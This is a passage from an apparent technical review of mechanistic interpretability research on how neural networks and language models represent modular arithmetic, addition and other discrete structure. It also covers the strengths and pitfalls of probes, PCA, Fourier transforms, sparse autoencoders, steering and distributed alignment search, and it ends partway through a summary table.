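1. The greatest common divisors of 4 and 3 with 15 are 1 and 3. The product's is their least common multiple, 3, so the answer is in the class {3, 6, 9, 12}.
2. The local identity of this class is 6. For example, 6·12 = 72, which leaves remainder 12.
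3. Each candidate c has a local inverse c♯, for which c·c♯ = 6. The local inverse of 12 is 3, because 12·3 = 36, which leaves remainder 6.
4. The score of each candidate is

score(c) = tr ρ(4·3·c♯)

where ρ is a matrix representation of this class. As before, the trace is largest at the identity, which is now 6. The class consists of the powers of 3, so one suitable ρ turns a circle by 90 degrees for each factor of 3. Its trace is twice the cosine of the angle:

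| Candidate c | Local inverse c♯ | 4·3·c♯ modulo 15 | Angle | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3 | 6 | 0° | 2 |
| 3 | 12 | 9 | 180° | −2 |
| 6 | 6 | 12 | 270° | 0 |
| 9 | 9 | 3 | 90° | 0 |

The right answer, 12, has the highest score. However, these scores only compare candidates within one class, so the network must also reject the other eleven numbers. Chen and colleagues call this step routing and suggest that attention takes part in it.

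### A network that multiplies modulo 165

Chen and colleagues tested this account on a one-layer transformer of the same design as the one that adds modulo 113. They trained it on 30% of the 27,225 products modulo 165, and it eventually learned to answer the rest. Since 165 = 3·5·11, there are eight classes.

To analyse the embeddings, they sorted the numbers in each class by that class's group structure and applied a Fourier transform. They then used the main frequencies to predict the logits. The table leaves out the class that contains only 0, and the embedding results leave out the two other smallest classes, where nearly every frequency matters.

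| Greatest common divisor with 165 | Numbers in class | Main frequencies | Embedding variance explained | Logit variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 8 of 79 | 97.0% | 71.2% |
| 3 | 40 | 7 of 39 | 96.8% | 76.5% |
| 5 | 20 | 5 of 19 | 95.0% | 86.9% |
| 11 | 8 | 4 of 7 | 99.1% | 86.8% |
| 15 | 10 | 4 of 9 | 94.3% | 95.2% |
| 33 | 4 | | | 80.2% |
| 55 | 2 | | | 99.4% |

The embeddings are good evidence that the network's representation reflects the classes. A few frequencies account for nearly all the variance in the larger classes, and each class takes up fewer dimensions than a random set of numbers of the same size. Related classes also share frequencies. For example, the numbers in the classes for 3 and 5 all have a nonzero remainder modulo 11, and the network appears to encode that remainder with the same frequencies in both classes.

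This sharing suggests a simpler explanation, that the network may multiply modulo 3, 5 and 11 separately, which is equivalent to multiplying modulo 165. If it also recorded which of the three remainders were zero, its embeddings would also fall into eight classes, without the network needing to identify the class as a separate step. The published evidence doesn't clearly favour either explanation.

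The evidence for routing is weaker. In one attention head, the attention from the equals sign to the first number forms blocks that match the classes, while the other three heads show finer patterns. That head therefore responds to the classes of the two inputs, but the network may not yet have computed the class of their product. The same head writes almost entirely along eight directions, which align with the embeddings of all the larger classes, so it doesn't send each class to a separate subspace. Chen and colleagues also trained an MLP without attention, which learned the task faster and performed equally well, so attention isn't necessary for whatever routing the task requires.

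The account fits best in some of the small classes, where there are fewer logits to explain. The class for 55 has only two members, so its 99.4% reflects a single difference between two logits. The fit is worst for products of two invertible numbers, where the original group algorithm should already apply, so missing inverses probably don't cause most of the unexplained variance there. Chen and colleagues suggest nonlinear scaling or small corrections for particular classes. They compared logits only within the correct class, so the fit doesn't test how the network rejects candidates from other classes.

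*Multiplication Beyond Groups* does not reconstruct how the MLP combines the two inputs, the step where the multiplication should happen, and it describes all its evidence as correlational. It is a workshop paper, and its main results come from a single random seed. Other seeds and three other moduli (113, 143 and 154) gave similar patterns in the embeddings, attention and MLP.

All four moduli are square-free, as are about 61% of whole numbers. The account doesn't cover moduli that aren't square-free. Modulo 4, for example, 2 is alone in its class, but 2·2 = 0, which is in a different class. The class of 2 therefore has no local identity, and the scoring rule fails again.

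### Predictions that follow classes of inputs

François Charton's studies of other arithmetic tasks also found that transformers divide inputs into classes. The studies examined only inputs and outputs, so they can show which inputs a network treats alike but not how its activations encode the classes.

In *Learning the greatest common divisor*, Charton (2023) trained small transformers to compute the greatest common divisor of two numbers up to a million, written as digits in a chosen base. The base-10 network answered correctly for 84.7% of random pairs, although it had learned only 13 of the possible answers from 1 to 100. High accuracy is easy to reach because 61% of random pairs have a greatest common divisor of 1.

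The errors were systematic because the network had in effect learned a short list of divisors and output the largest one that divided both inputs. In base 10, the list contained products of 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 with 1, 5 or 25. For most of these divisors, a number's last digits show whether it is divisible. When the correct answer was 15, the network output 5, and when it was 7, the network output 1. It gave the same output for nearly all pairs with the same greatest common divisor.

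The network learned other primes later and suddenly. In base 1000, it made no visible progress for about 100 epochs of 300,000 training examples each. Its accuracy on pairs whose greatest common divisor is 3 then rose from 0.2% to 93% within five epochs, and it learned multiples of 3 after that. Charton compares the process to a sieve, in which each new prime splits the existing classes in two.

In another experiment, he made all greatest common divisors equally common in training. In base 10, the network still gave the same answer for all pairs whose greatest common divisor was 1, 3, 7 or 9, but that answer was 1 at epoch 266, 73 at epoch 268 and 7 at epoch 269. The network had learned to group these pairs, but its answer for the group kept changing. In base 1000, this pattern eventually broke down, and the network gave 18 different answers within one group. It still went on to learn 95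 of the 100 greatest common divisors, so a network can get better at a task while its predictions become harder to summarise.

Charton and Narayanan (2025), in *Transformers know more than they can tell*, studied a task with two loops. Starting from an odd number n, one replaces n with (3n + 1)/2 until the result is even, and then halves it until the result is odd. For example, 11 becomes 17, then 26, then 13. If the first loop runs k times and the second runs j times, the result is

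((3/2)^k · (n + 1) − 1) / 2^j

Both loop lengths depend on the last binary digits of n. In binary, 11 is 1011, which ends in two 1s, so the first loop runs twice.

One network was trained for each base from 2 to 57. After about 300 million examples, accuracy ranged from 25% in base 3 to 99.7% in base 24. All the networks learned the same classes of inputs in the same order, and each class has its own pair of loop lengths. The base-11 network was right on at least 96% of inputs that leave remainder 1, 9 or 11 when divided by 16, and on less than 1% of all others. These three remainders cover 37.5% of odd numbers, which is close to the network's overall accuracy of 37%.

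In over 90% of errors, the network's answer matched what the formula gives for the wrong loop lengths. This suggests that the networks find the loop lengths and carry out the calculation in separable steps, since they can get the lengths wrong and still apply the formula correctly. Chen and colleagues don't have comparable evidence that their network identifies a class before it scores the candidates.

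### Ordinary addition on several circles

Language models learn to add ordinary integers from general text. This task has inverses, since subtracting 5 undoes adding 5. But it has no modulus, so no circle fits all the numbers.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The models were right on 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% of these sums respectively. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models represent each number a as a generalised helix:

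helix(a) = C·B(a)
B(a) = [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T)] for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

Each period T has one pair of waves, and C is a matrix fitted to the activations. The helix combines a straight line with four circles. For instance, the number 17 has position 7 on the circle with period 10 and position 17 on the circle with period 100.

"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" tested whether GPT-J uses the helix by running the model on a sum and replacing the activation of the first number with the helix for a different number. This raised the logit of the answer to the new sum by up to 7.21, compared with 8.34 when the replacement was the different number's real activation. An approximation using the nine directions in which the activations vary most achieved 6.13, and a nine-term polynomial achieved 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no such effect. This is strong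 evidence that the helix holds most of the information GPT-J needs for addition. The helix did worse than the nine-direction approximation on integer division, on multiplication by 1.5 and on solving x − a = 0, so it probably isn't a complete description of how GPT-J represents numbers.

Kantamneni and Tegmark argue that GPT-J then adds with the clock method from modular addition. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for a and b to the last token. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for a + b, and later layers turn it into logits. About 1% of the MLP neurons were enough to answer 80% of the prompts. But Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that combines the two helices into one, so they have good evidence for what the layers compute but little for how they compute it. The helix for a + b also had a weaker effect in Llama than in the other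 two models.

The smaller circles help for the same reason that extra frequencies help in modular addition. If later layers scored answers by adding one cosine per circle, the right answer would score only 0.002 above its neighbours with the largest circle alone, but 2.88 above them with all four circles at equal weight. It would score just 0.19 above numbers 10 away, because those numbers fall at the same points as the right answer on the three smaller circles. In GPT-J the circles with longer periods are larger, which would widen that last gap.

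Other work finds base-10 structure too. *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (2024) reports a separate circle for each decimal digit of a number in Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. Moving an activation five steps around one of these circles often changed the corresponding digit as expected. *The Shape of Addition* examines sums of more than two numbers and describes activations that cluster around digits and shift continuously with the carry. It attributes errors to noise that moves an activation towards the wrong digit.

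### Many small rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, argue that language models don't use a single algorithm for arithmetic. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two sizes of Llama 3 on all four basic operations. In Llama 3 8B, a set of attention heads and MLPs accounted for 96% of the model's performance, on a measure based on the logit of the right answer. About 200 neurons per layer in the later MLPs were enough for each operation.

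Many of these neurons respond to simple patterns. For example, one is active for subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, such as 226 − 68 = 158, and it raises the logits of numbers in that range. If a second neuron raises the logits of numbers that end in 8, both neurons promote 158, 168 and 178, and further rules can narrow the answer down. Nikankin and colleagues call this combination of rules a bag of heuristics.

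They defined several types of rule by hand and matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one. A neuron counted as a match if there was enough overlap between the prompts that activated it most and those that the rule predicts. When they switched off all the neurons for one rule, accuracy fell from about 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on prompts where the rule applies, and by less on other prompts. So the rules have some of the specific effects one would expect, though the model still answers many prompts correctly without any one of them.

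They also looked at why the model makes mistakes. Prompts that it answered incorrectly had, if anything, more matching neurons than those it answered correctly, but these neurons gave slightly less total support to the right answer. A weak or incomplete response from the neurons therefore seems to explain the mistakes better than a shortage of rules does.

### Llama's shared addition module

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama 3.1 8B adds ordinary integers to calculate with weekdays and months, even though it represents both on circles, which would seem to suit modular addition. To find the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* (2026) presents the same work for a wider audience.

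The researchers used an optimisation method to search for a small subspace holding one variable, such as the starting month. They then tested whether copying the contents of that subspace from another prompt changed the answer as expected. Just before the MLP in layer 18, they could replace the starting month with a success rate above 95%. Just after it, that rate dropped by about 80 percentage points, and they could replace the answer instead. The same pattern appeared for weekdays, hours and plain addition.

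They then copied activations between tasks. When they copied the answer subspace from month prompts into a plain addition prompt, the model gave different numbers for sums of 3 and 15, even though both mean March. A model that rotated around a circle of twelve months would represent these sums identically. Overall, the model gave the expected sum in over 60% of cases, counting answers exactly 100 too high. Copying in the other direction also worked. For example, an activation from 6 + 8 led the model to answer "February". This is the best evidence for the shared mechanism, because the researchers had searched for the subspaces in each task separately.

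It also helps explain the model's errors. Llama answered every month question correctly when the sum was at most 12, but only 55% when the sum was larger. For questions it got wrong, such as twenty months after October, the copied activation still produced the correct sum in 63% of cases. The model often adds correctly and then fails to convert the sum into a month. Feucht and colleagues did not study how the conversion works.

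These results are consistent with the finding that language models use the weekday circle. The circle is present where the model reads the day's name, and moving a day's position on it can change the input to the addition. Feucht and colleagues could not reliably find a circle for the answer at the last token, where the addition takes place, until layers 22 to 25.

The model represents the sum itself on circles with periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. All of these divide 100, so 14 and 114 have the same position on every circle. This could explain the answers that were 100 too high. Feucht and colleagues suggest that representing hundreds is unnecessary in these tasks because the sums are small.

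The researchers traced most of the addition in layer 18 to 28 neurons, or about 0.2% of its MLP. Switching these off reduced accuracy on plain addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the others reduced it only to 86%. The neurons form groups, one for each period, and each group writes to the circle with the same period. Two of the neurons track whether the sum is odd or even. When the researchers removed this pair, probability moved from the right answer to neighbouring numbers with the wrong parity.

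The researchers could also change the model's answer by moving the sum to a different position on all the relevant circles at once, but they had to make the circles ten times their natural size. Goodfire presents this as proof that the model uses the circles, but acknowledges in a footnote that this explanation is incomplete. Needing such large edits suggests that later layers also use information outside these circles. The study covers only one model and only questions that count forward.

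### How far the accounts conflict

The three accounts conflict less than their titles suggest. A neuron that responds to sums ending in 8 implements one of the heuristics, but it could do this by reading the circle with period 10 and responding only near position 8. A neuron that responds to a range of results could be reading a circle with a long period. When Kantamneni and Tegmark modelled the inputs to GPT-J's most important neurons as sums of waves with periods like these, the fitted inputs gave about 75% of the performance of the real inputs. Nikankin and colleagues accept that models use Fourier features but regard them as only part of the mechanism.

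The accounts may also describe different stages of the computation. In Llama, the neurons that add are in layer 18, while the heuristics span layer 16 onwards. Many of the later heuristics could be converting a finished sum into logits.

Researchers still disagree about whether the neurons work together. Nikankin and colleagues describe unrelated rules that each add a little support for certain answers. In Llama's addition module, the neurons in a group write in different directions on the same circle, and their sum points to the right position, which looks more like one organised calculation. The models' errors don't settle the question, because an imprecise algorithm would also make mistakes.

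The clock method isn't established either. It requires multiplying a term that depends on a by one that depends on b. Llama's MLPs are well suited to this because each neuron multiplies two values computed separately from its input. In the calendar and clock-time tasks, one value depends on a and the other on b in about 17 of the 28 neurons. But in plain addition, both values depend on both numbers in all 28 neurons, so researchers have not yet found the clock's multiplication in its simple form.

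The circles currently seem to describe addition better than the heuristics do, since they predict what happens when researchers copy a sum from one task to another. The heuristics may describe multiplication and division better. The helix fit less well on the versions of those tasks that Kantamneni and Tegmark tried, and roughly 45% of the important neurons for each operation were unique to that operation. Both accounts come mainly from models that read a whole number as one token. Models that read numbers digit by digit need extra steps to combine the digits and might add quite differently.

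## Which geometric tools still work

Researchers at first missed the circles in networks that multiply modulo 113 because they had assumed the wrong order for the numbers. Every common tool for studying activations similarly assumes something about how they are arranged, and discrete or algebraic structure often violates that assumption.

### Linear probes

A linear probe estimates the value of a variable from a weighted sum of an activation's entries. The activations can form any shape, so probes can work on separate points, circles and even the fractal of belief states. They fail when the network stores the value in a form that no weighted sum can recover, as in some of the networks that Saurez and colleagues trained to divide modulo 97.

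A successful probe can also mislead, especially when the variable has few values. Suppose a network represents the seven weekdays on one circle. A linear probe in two dimensions is a straight line, and no line separates Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the other four days. The best one classifies five of the seven correctly. But if the network uses all three circles from the modulo 7 example, the days form a regular simplex in six dimensions, where a probe can perfectly fit any of the 128 ways to label the days "yes" or "no". A perfect score therefore doesn't show that the network uses the distinction. Holding out a day doesn't help, because a probe that fits the other six can still give either answer for the seventh.

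Saurez and colleagues propose a probe that avoids this problem because it needs no training. To find the direction for France, they take the model's activation for the word "France" and subtract the average over all the country names. They check whether the activations for phrases such as "the country of the Eiffel Tower" point the same way. On four sets of categories in Llama 3 8B, the class name matched its own descriptions better than those of other classes in 86% to 98% of attention heads. The method needs a word for each value, and the values of a machine's hidden state usually don't have names.

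### Principal components

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which activations vary most. Researchers often plot the top two or three and look for a shape, which assumes that the important structure has the largest variance.

The simplex of weekdays breaks this assumption, since the seven points vary equally in all six directions. Any two perpendicular directions capture exactly a third of the variance, and noise decides which ones PCA returns. One plot could show the days around a heptagon in calendar order, another could show a heptagon in the order 0, 4, 1, 5, 2, 6, 3, and a third could show no ring at all. (Persistent homology also needs someone to separate the frequencies first, and estimates of local dimension don't identify the operation either.)

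PCA is more reliable for counting dimensions. In the transformer that tracked five independent processes, the low dimension count was good evidence for five separate beliefs, even without a plot.

### A network small enough to plot

Mahajne and Moldwin avoided projections by giving their plus-sign network only two dimensions. With 12 tokens and 8 positions, the attention layer can receive only 96 different vectors, so they could plot every possible query, key and value. They also plotted the network's prediction at each point of the plane. They could read the network's procedure from these plots. The plus sign attends to the latest even number, and that number's value vector moves the plus sign's vector into the region where the network predicts the correct answer.

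The plots also show why this move works. The value vectors lie in the same order as the zones for the even numbers, so adding a value vector pushes the point in the right direction. The layout developed as the model learned the task. The error rate stayed roughly flat for the first 7,500 training steps, and the even and odd numbers separated between steps 5,000 and 10,000.

The geometry also explains how the network could fail, which the rule alone does not. The network adds the token vector x and the position vector p before it computes the key, so for a query q the score is a sum of two parts:

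score = q·(K·x) + q·(K·p)

The network rules out odd numbers and picks the latest even one in a single step, by scoring every token. For the right token to score highest, moving one position later must affect the score more than any difference between even numbers, and the gap between even and odd numbers must affect it more than the whole range of positions. A longer context makes it harder to meet both conditions. So "copy the most recent even number" describes what the network does on eight tokens, but the same layout might not work on eighty.

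Mahajne and Moldwin knew the rule in advance, which made the plots much easier to read. Their method also doesn't scale, because larger networks need more dimensions and therefore a projection.

### Fourier transforms

A Fourier transform splits a list of values into waves. The result depends on the order of the list, so using the transform to interpret a network assumes that this order reflects the operation the network performs.

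Take the numbers 1 to 6 modulo 7. The squares are 1, 2 and 4, because 1² = 1, 3² = 9 = 2 and 2² = 4. Mark each square +1 and each of the others −1, and give 0 the value zero:

| Number | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark | 0 | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |

If s(n) is the mark of n, the transform at frequency k is

F(k) = Σ s(n)·e^(−2πikn/7)

At k = 1, the cosine terms cancel because n and 7 − n have opposite marks. The sine terms add up to a magnitude of

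2 × (0.782 + 0.975 − 0.434) = 2.646 = √7

The other nonzero frequencies have exactly the same magnitude. Changing the frequency from 1 to k is the same as multiplying every number by k, which only reorders the terms and either keeps all the marks or flips them all. Someone looking for a few strong frequencies would find six equal ones and might conclude that the marks had no structure.

Now list the same numbers as powers of 3:

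| Exponent | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| Mark | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |

The signs alternate because multiplying by 3 always turns a square into a non-square and vice versa. A transform of these six values has magnitude 6 at frequency 3 and is zero at every other frequency. The transform works this well once we have guessed that the operation is multiplication.

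A flat result therefore means either that the order is wrong or that there is nothing to find. Trying many orders until one gives a clean result risks a false positive. Of the 720 ways to order six numbers, 72 make these signs alternate, so one random order in ten would look like a discovery. With the 112 nonzero numbers modulo 113, the chance is less than one in 10³², so a clean result there is very strong evidence.

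Some operations have no suitable order, and researchers needed to know the algebra before they could find an alternative. For permutations, they had to replace the waves with irreducible representations (irreps), and for multiplication modulo 165, Chen and colleagues had to sort each class of numbers separately.

### Sparse autoencoders

An SAE assumes that each activation is a sum of a few directions, with strengths that are never negative. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, asked what an SAE learns when activations are really sums of points on curved surfaces. They distinguish three outcomes:

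- **Capture:** the same small group of directions is active everywhere on the surface, and their strengths work as coordinates.
- **Shattering:** each direction covers one patch of the surface, and distant patches share almost no directions.
- **Dilution:** many directions overlap, and no small group accounts for the whole surface.

The first experiment used SAEs trained on artificial data that mixed 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and Möbius strips. The SAEs captured the shapes best when they could use about four directions per input. With fewer directions the shapes shattered, and with more they became diluted.

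Bhalla and colleagues then trained five types of SAE on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, using 500 million tokens, and kept those that explained at least 85% of the variance. None achieved capture. When they added directions one at a time to rebuild a surface, the fit kept improving well past the number of dimensions the surface occupies. For calendar years, most SAEs learned some features that peaked every ten years and others that marked the decade. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* gives the example of temperature, where one feature responds to cold weather and another to extreme heat.

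Shattering hides the structure of a curve, but it may be the right result for a discrete variable, where we want a separate feature for each value. In Llama, different SAE features responded to different weekdays. The SAE may have cut a smooth circle into seven pieces, or it may have correctly found seven separate values, and we can't tell which from the features alone. A list of seven features also leaves out the algebra, such as the fact that three days after Monday is Thursday.

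A group of features can reveal more than any one of them. Bhalla and colleagues compared ways of grouping features, using three features each for colours, weekdays and temperature. Comparing the features' directions did not recover the groups. Measuring how often features were active together worked better, as did fitting an Ising model, which estimates how strongly each pair of features promotes or suppresses one another after accounting for the rest. The Ising model should also suit discrete variables, because the values of one variable exclude each other, which produces strong negative links. It could therefore find the set of weekdays without knowing their order. However, the comparison used only nine features, and Bhalla and colleagues describe grouping features after training as a workaround.

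### Steering along lines and curves

Steering means changing an activation to change the output in a chosen way. The usual method adds a fixed vector, which moves the activation in a straight line. This assumes that the points along the line are meaningful to later layers.

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, compared this with steering along a curve. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What is four days after Monday?" and averaged the layer 28 activations for each answer. They fitted one smooth curve through these averages and another through the model's average output probabilities. Then they moved the activation from one answer to another in 50 steps, either along the curve or in a straight line, and measured how far the outputs strayed from the curve of normal outputs. Lower numbers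 are better:

| Task | Along the curve | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

On average, the curve did 2.8 times better. Moving along the curve from Monday to Thursday made Tuesday and then Wednesday the most likely answer. Along the straight line, probability jumped between days that are not neighbours, and Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks* shows cases where the predicted words weren't weekdays.

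The researchers also searched for activations that would produce the curve of normal outputs. For weekdays, the resulting path fitted the activation curve with an R² of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for a straight line. The fit was weaker for ages, at 0.47 compared with 0.24 for a straight line.

This is good evidence that the order of the values matters to the model, but weaker evidence about the gaps between them. The curve from Monday to Thursday passes through the real averages for Tuesday and Wednesday, where the outputs are normal almost by definition, and the straight line misses them. Comparing only neighbouring days would be more informative, since no valid state lies between them. Layer 28 also comes well after layer 18, where Llama does its addition, so these edits change a finished answer and don't test how the model computes it.

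Wurgaft and colleagues also tested clearly discrete values. They assigned unrelated words to the points of a 5 × 5 grid and showed the model a long random walk between neighbouring points. After fitting a surface to the activations, they could move the prediction up and down the grid without moving it sideways. So a smooth surface can help control a representation of 25 unrelated words, as long as some of the words are neighbours on the grid.

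### What a midpoint does

The midpoint between two valid states has no fixed meaning in a discrete code. Take the activations for Monday and Wednesday and average them. Suppose the network scores each day by adding up cosines, as in modular addition. The scores then depend on which circles it uses:

| Day | Circle with k = 1 | Circle with k = 2 | All three circles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, Wednesday | 0.389 | 0.050 | 1.25 |
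| Tuesday | 0.623 | −0.223 | −0.5 |
| Thursday, Sunday | −0.139 | 0.200 | −0.5 |
| Friday, Saturday | −0.562 | −0.139 | −0.5 |

With k = 1, the midpoint of Monday and Wednesday is closest to Tuesday, the day between them. With k = 2, it is closest to Thursday and Sunday, which have no obvious connection to Monday and Wednesday. With all three circles, Monday and Wednesday tie for the highest score, and Tuesday scores no higher than Saturday.

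All three networks could do exact arithmetic modulo 7, so a strange result halfway between two states is not evidence that a representation is wrong or that the model doesn't use it. If later layers respond in steps, as with the plateaus in GPT-2, a tie between two days will probably resolve to one of them. Interpolation can still show where the output switches and whether a third state lies in between.

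### Tasks that pull numbers apart

The distances between representations can also depend on the task. Zhang, Lin and Chen (2026), in *The Geometric Price of Discrete Logic*, gave the open model Qwen2.5 the numbers from 1 to 200 with different instructions. For each number, they measured how its final activation changed compared with a task that only required repeating the number. They subtracted the average change over all numbers, removed the part along the original activation, and compared the directions that remained. A similarity of 1 means that two numbers moved in the same direction, and −1 means that they moved in opposite directions:

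| Task | Numbers in the same class | Numbers in different classes |
|---|---|---|
| Is it above 100? | 0.645 | −0.198 |
| Is it odd or even? | 0.576 | −0.235 |
| Is it prime? | 0.409 | −0.120 |
| Prompt with a professor's (possibly wrong) opinion | 0.351 | 0.319 |

On the three logical tasks, the model moved numbers with different answers farther apart. The professor's opinion did not have this effect, and Zhang and colleagues suggest this explains why models agree with false claims.

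They also argue that linear accounts fall short because logical tasks must bend or tear the space of numbers, but the negative similarities don't establish this. Suppose a parity question adds one fixed vector to every even number and another to every odd number. If there are equally many of each, subtracting the average change leaves two exactly opposite vectors, so a linear parity feature could produce negative similarities without any bending. The changes do vary within each class, which is some evidence of distortion, but other information in the prompt could also cause this variation.

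Zhang and colleagues tested whether the model uses these changes by subtracting the vector for each class while the model answered. They kept only numbers that the model already classified correctly, so accuracy on parity started at 100%. It fell to 38.57% after the subtraction. Guessing would give about 50%, so the edit seems to have pushed some numbers towards the wrong answer instead of just erasing their parity. This makes it plausible that the model uses the vectors, though it is weaker evidence than a swap that produced a specific answer predicted in advance.

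A plot of a model's activations for numbers under one instruction may not apply under another. The activations for 2 and 3 can be close together when the model repeats the numbers and far apart when it judges their parity.

### Distributed alignment search

Distributed alignment search (DAS) starts from a proposed algorithm instead of a shape. It looks for a subspace of the activations that behaves like one of the algorithm's variables. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced the method, which works as follows:

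1. Choose a variable in the algorithm, an activation in the network, and a number of dimensions d.
2. Run the network on two inputs, called the base and the source.
3. Rotate both activations with a matrix R. Replace the first d entries of the base with those of the source, and rotate the result back.
4. Let the network finish its computation with this edited activation.
5. Make the same swap in the algorithm, giving the variable its value from the source.
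6. Adjust R until the network's output matches the algorithm's output as often as possible, leaving the network's own weights unchanged.

The share of matches on new pairs of inputs is called the interchange intervention accuracy.

For example, a network might receive two pairs of objects and have to answer "yes" if both pairs are equal or both are unequal, and "no" otherwise. A natural algorithm computes whether the first pair is equal and whether the second pair is equal, then compares the results. Suppose the base input is A A B C. The first pair is equal and the second is not, so the answer is "no". The source input is D E F F, whose first pair is unequal. If we copy only the first pair's variable from the source into the base, both pairs should count as unequal, and the network should answer "yes".

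Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe a network trained on this task in which researchers could match the variables to sets of neurons only after a rotation. This makes sense because networks usually spread a variable over many neurons. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) extended the method so that training also sets the number of dimensions.

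DAS suits discrete variables well because it makes no assumption about how their values are arranged within the subspace. It also copies values the network produced, so it never needs to interpolate between them. The full edited activation can still be unnatural because it combines parts of activations from two inputs. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) examines this problem.

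### The objection to flexible maps

*A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) applies DAS to pronouns and takes a high score to mean that the network faithfully implements the proposed algorithm. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) argues that this conclusion depends on restricting the search to simple maps such as rotations.

They prove that if the map can be any reversible function, then every algorithm for a task aligns perfectly with every network that solves the task. The proof makes five assumptions:

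- It is possible to list all the inputs one by one, as with texts.
- Different inputs always produce different activations.
- In every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The steps of the algorithm fit the order of the network's layers.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly speaking, the activations contain enough information to identify both inputs, so a sufficiently flexible map can work as a lookup table. For each pair of inputs, it supplies an activation that leads to the output the algorithm requires, even if the network's own computation is nothing like the algorithm.

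Sutter and colleagues showed that training can find such maps in practice. They used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is Juana. The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records the order of the names. They replaced the rotation in DAS with a reversible neural network and applied the modified method to Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The alignment was perfect even for models with random weights, which can't do the task. It also worked on the two smallest trained models, which had never learned the task.

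One reply is to allow only rotations. In the largest Pythia model, rotations came close to a perfect score only towards the end of training, roughly as the model learned to do the task, so a high score with a rotation is informative. But this restriction assumes that networks store variables linearly, and some don't. Geiger and colleagues cite small recurrent networks that use a vector's direction to store a symbol and its length to store the symbol's position. In 2025 they knew of no comparable case in a pretrained language model.

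Geiger and colleagues place the objection in an older debate. The philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that if we allow any mapping between physical states and program states, almost any object runs almost any program. Geiger and colleagues accept that a claim about which algorithm a system runs depends on which mappings we allow, and they suggest judging a mapping by whether the resulting explanation generalises and makes useful predictions.

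Generalisation is a promising criterion. Sutter and colleagues point out that their proof guarantees only that a map exists, and that the map could be extremely overfitted. But the maps for untrained models also worked on held-out sentences of the same kind, so an ordinary test set is too weak. A better test would use new sentence patterns and always include an untrained network for comparison.

### Spurious variables in linear maps

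Restricting the map to linear functions doesn't fully solve the problem. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) showed that a linear map can connect two directions that the network itself never connects.

Suppose an activation has two entries, (g, n). The first is −1 for "man" and +1 for "woman", and later layers ignore it. The second controls the verb, which is plural if n is positive. Both "The man next to the counter" and "The woman next to the counter" have n = −1, so the network correctly predicts "is". Now describe the same activations with the coordinates

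(g, n − g)

For the man, these coordinates are (−1, 0). If we replace the first coordinate with the woman's, we get (1, 0), which converts back to g = 1 and n = 1. The network now predicts "are". Gender appears to control the verb only because our choice of coordinates tied g to n.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues found a more realistic case in Llama 3.1 8B, which adds two-digit numbers with over 99% accuracy. An earlier benchmark included the hypothesis that a model might use a variable for carrying the one. Searches that used only rotations failed to find this variable, but the researchers found it when they allowed a rotation followed by a linear map on just two dimensions. For example, copying the "no carry" value into the model's computation of 27 + 64 could change the answer from 91 to 81.

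But deleting the two dimensions only lowered accuracy from 99.1% to 98.8%, about as little as deleting random dimensions. Within them, the direction that separated sums with a carry from those without was perpendicular to the direction that changed the answer. In subject-verb number agreement, a genuine case, the two directions could line up. The same method could also make the carry change the answer by amounts other than 10, which no addition algorithm would do. Models can sometimes compensate for deleted parts, so the small drop isn't conclusive by itself, but together these checks make a strong case that the carry variable is spurious. The result also fits the finding that Llama adds whole numbers on circles, a method that may not need a separate carry.

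Even a genuine map leaves two related problems. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) examines whether more than one algorithm can explain the same network. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement between a network and an algorithm under every intervention does not necessarily show where the network represents each variable.

Llama's shared addition module contrasts with the carry variable. Feucht and colleagues also searched for subspaces, but the sums they found could be copied between tasks, and switching off a few neurons badly damaged addition. A spurious variable is unlikely to pass these transfer and deletion tests, so passing them adds strong evidence to a high swap score.

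### Tools and verdicts

| Tool | What it assumes | How it misleads | Verdict for discrete or algebraic structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | A weighted sum gives the variable | Fits any labels when there are few values and many dimensions | Good for finding information, weak evidence of use |
| PCA | The important structure varies most | Returns arbitrary views of evenly spread points | Good for counting dimensions, poor for identifying shapes |
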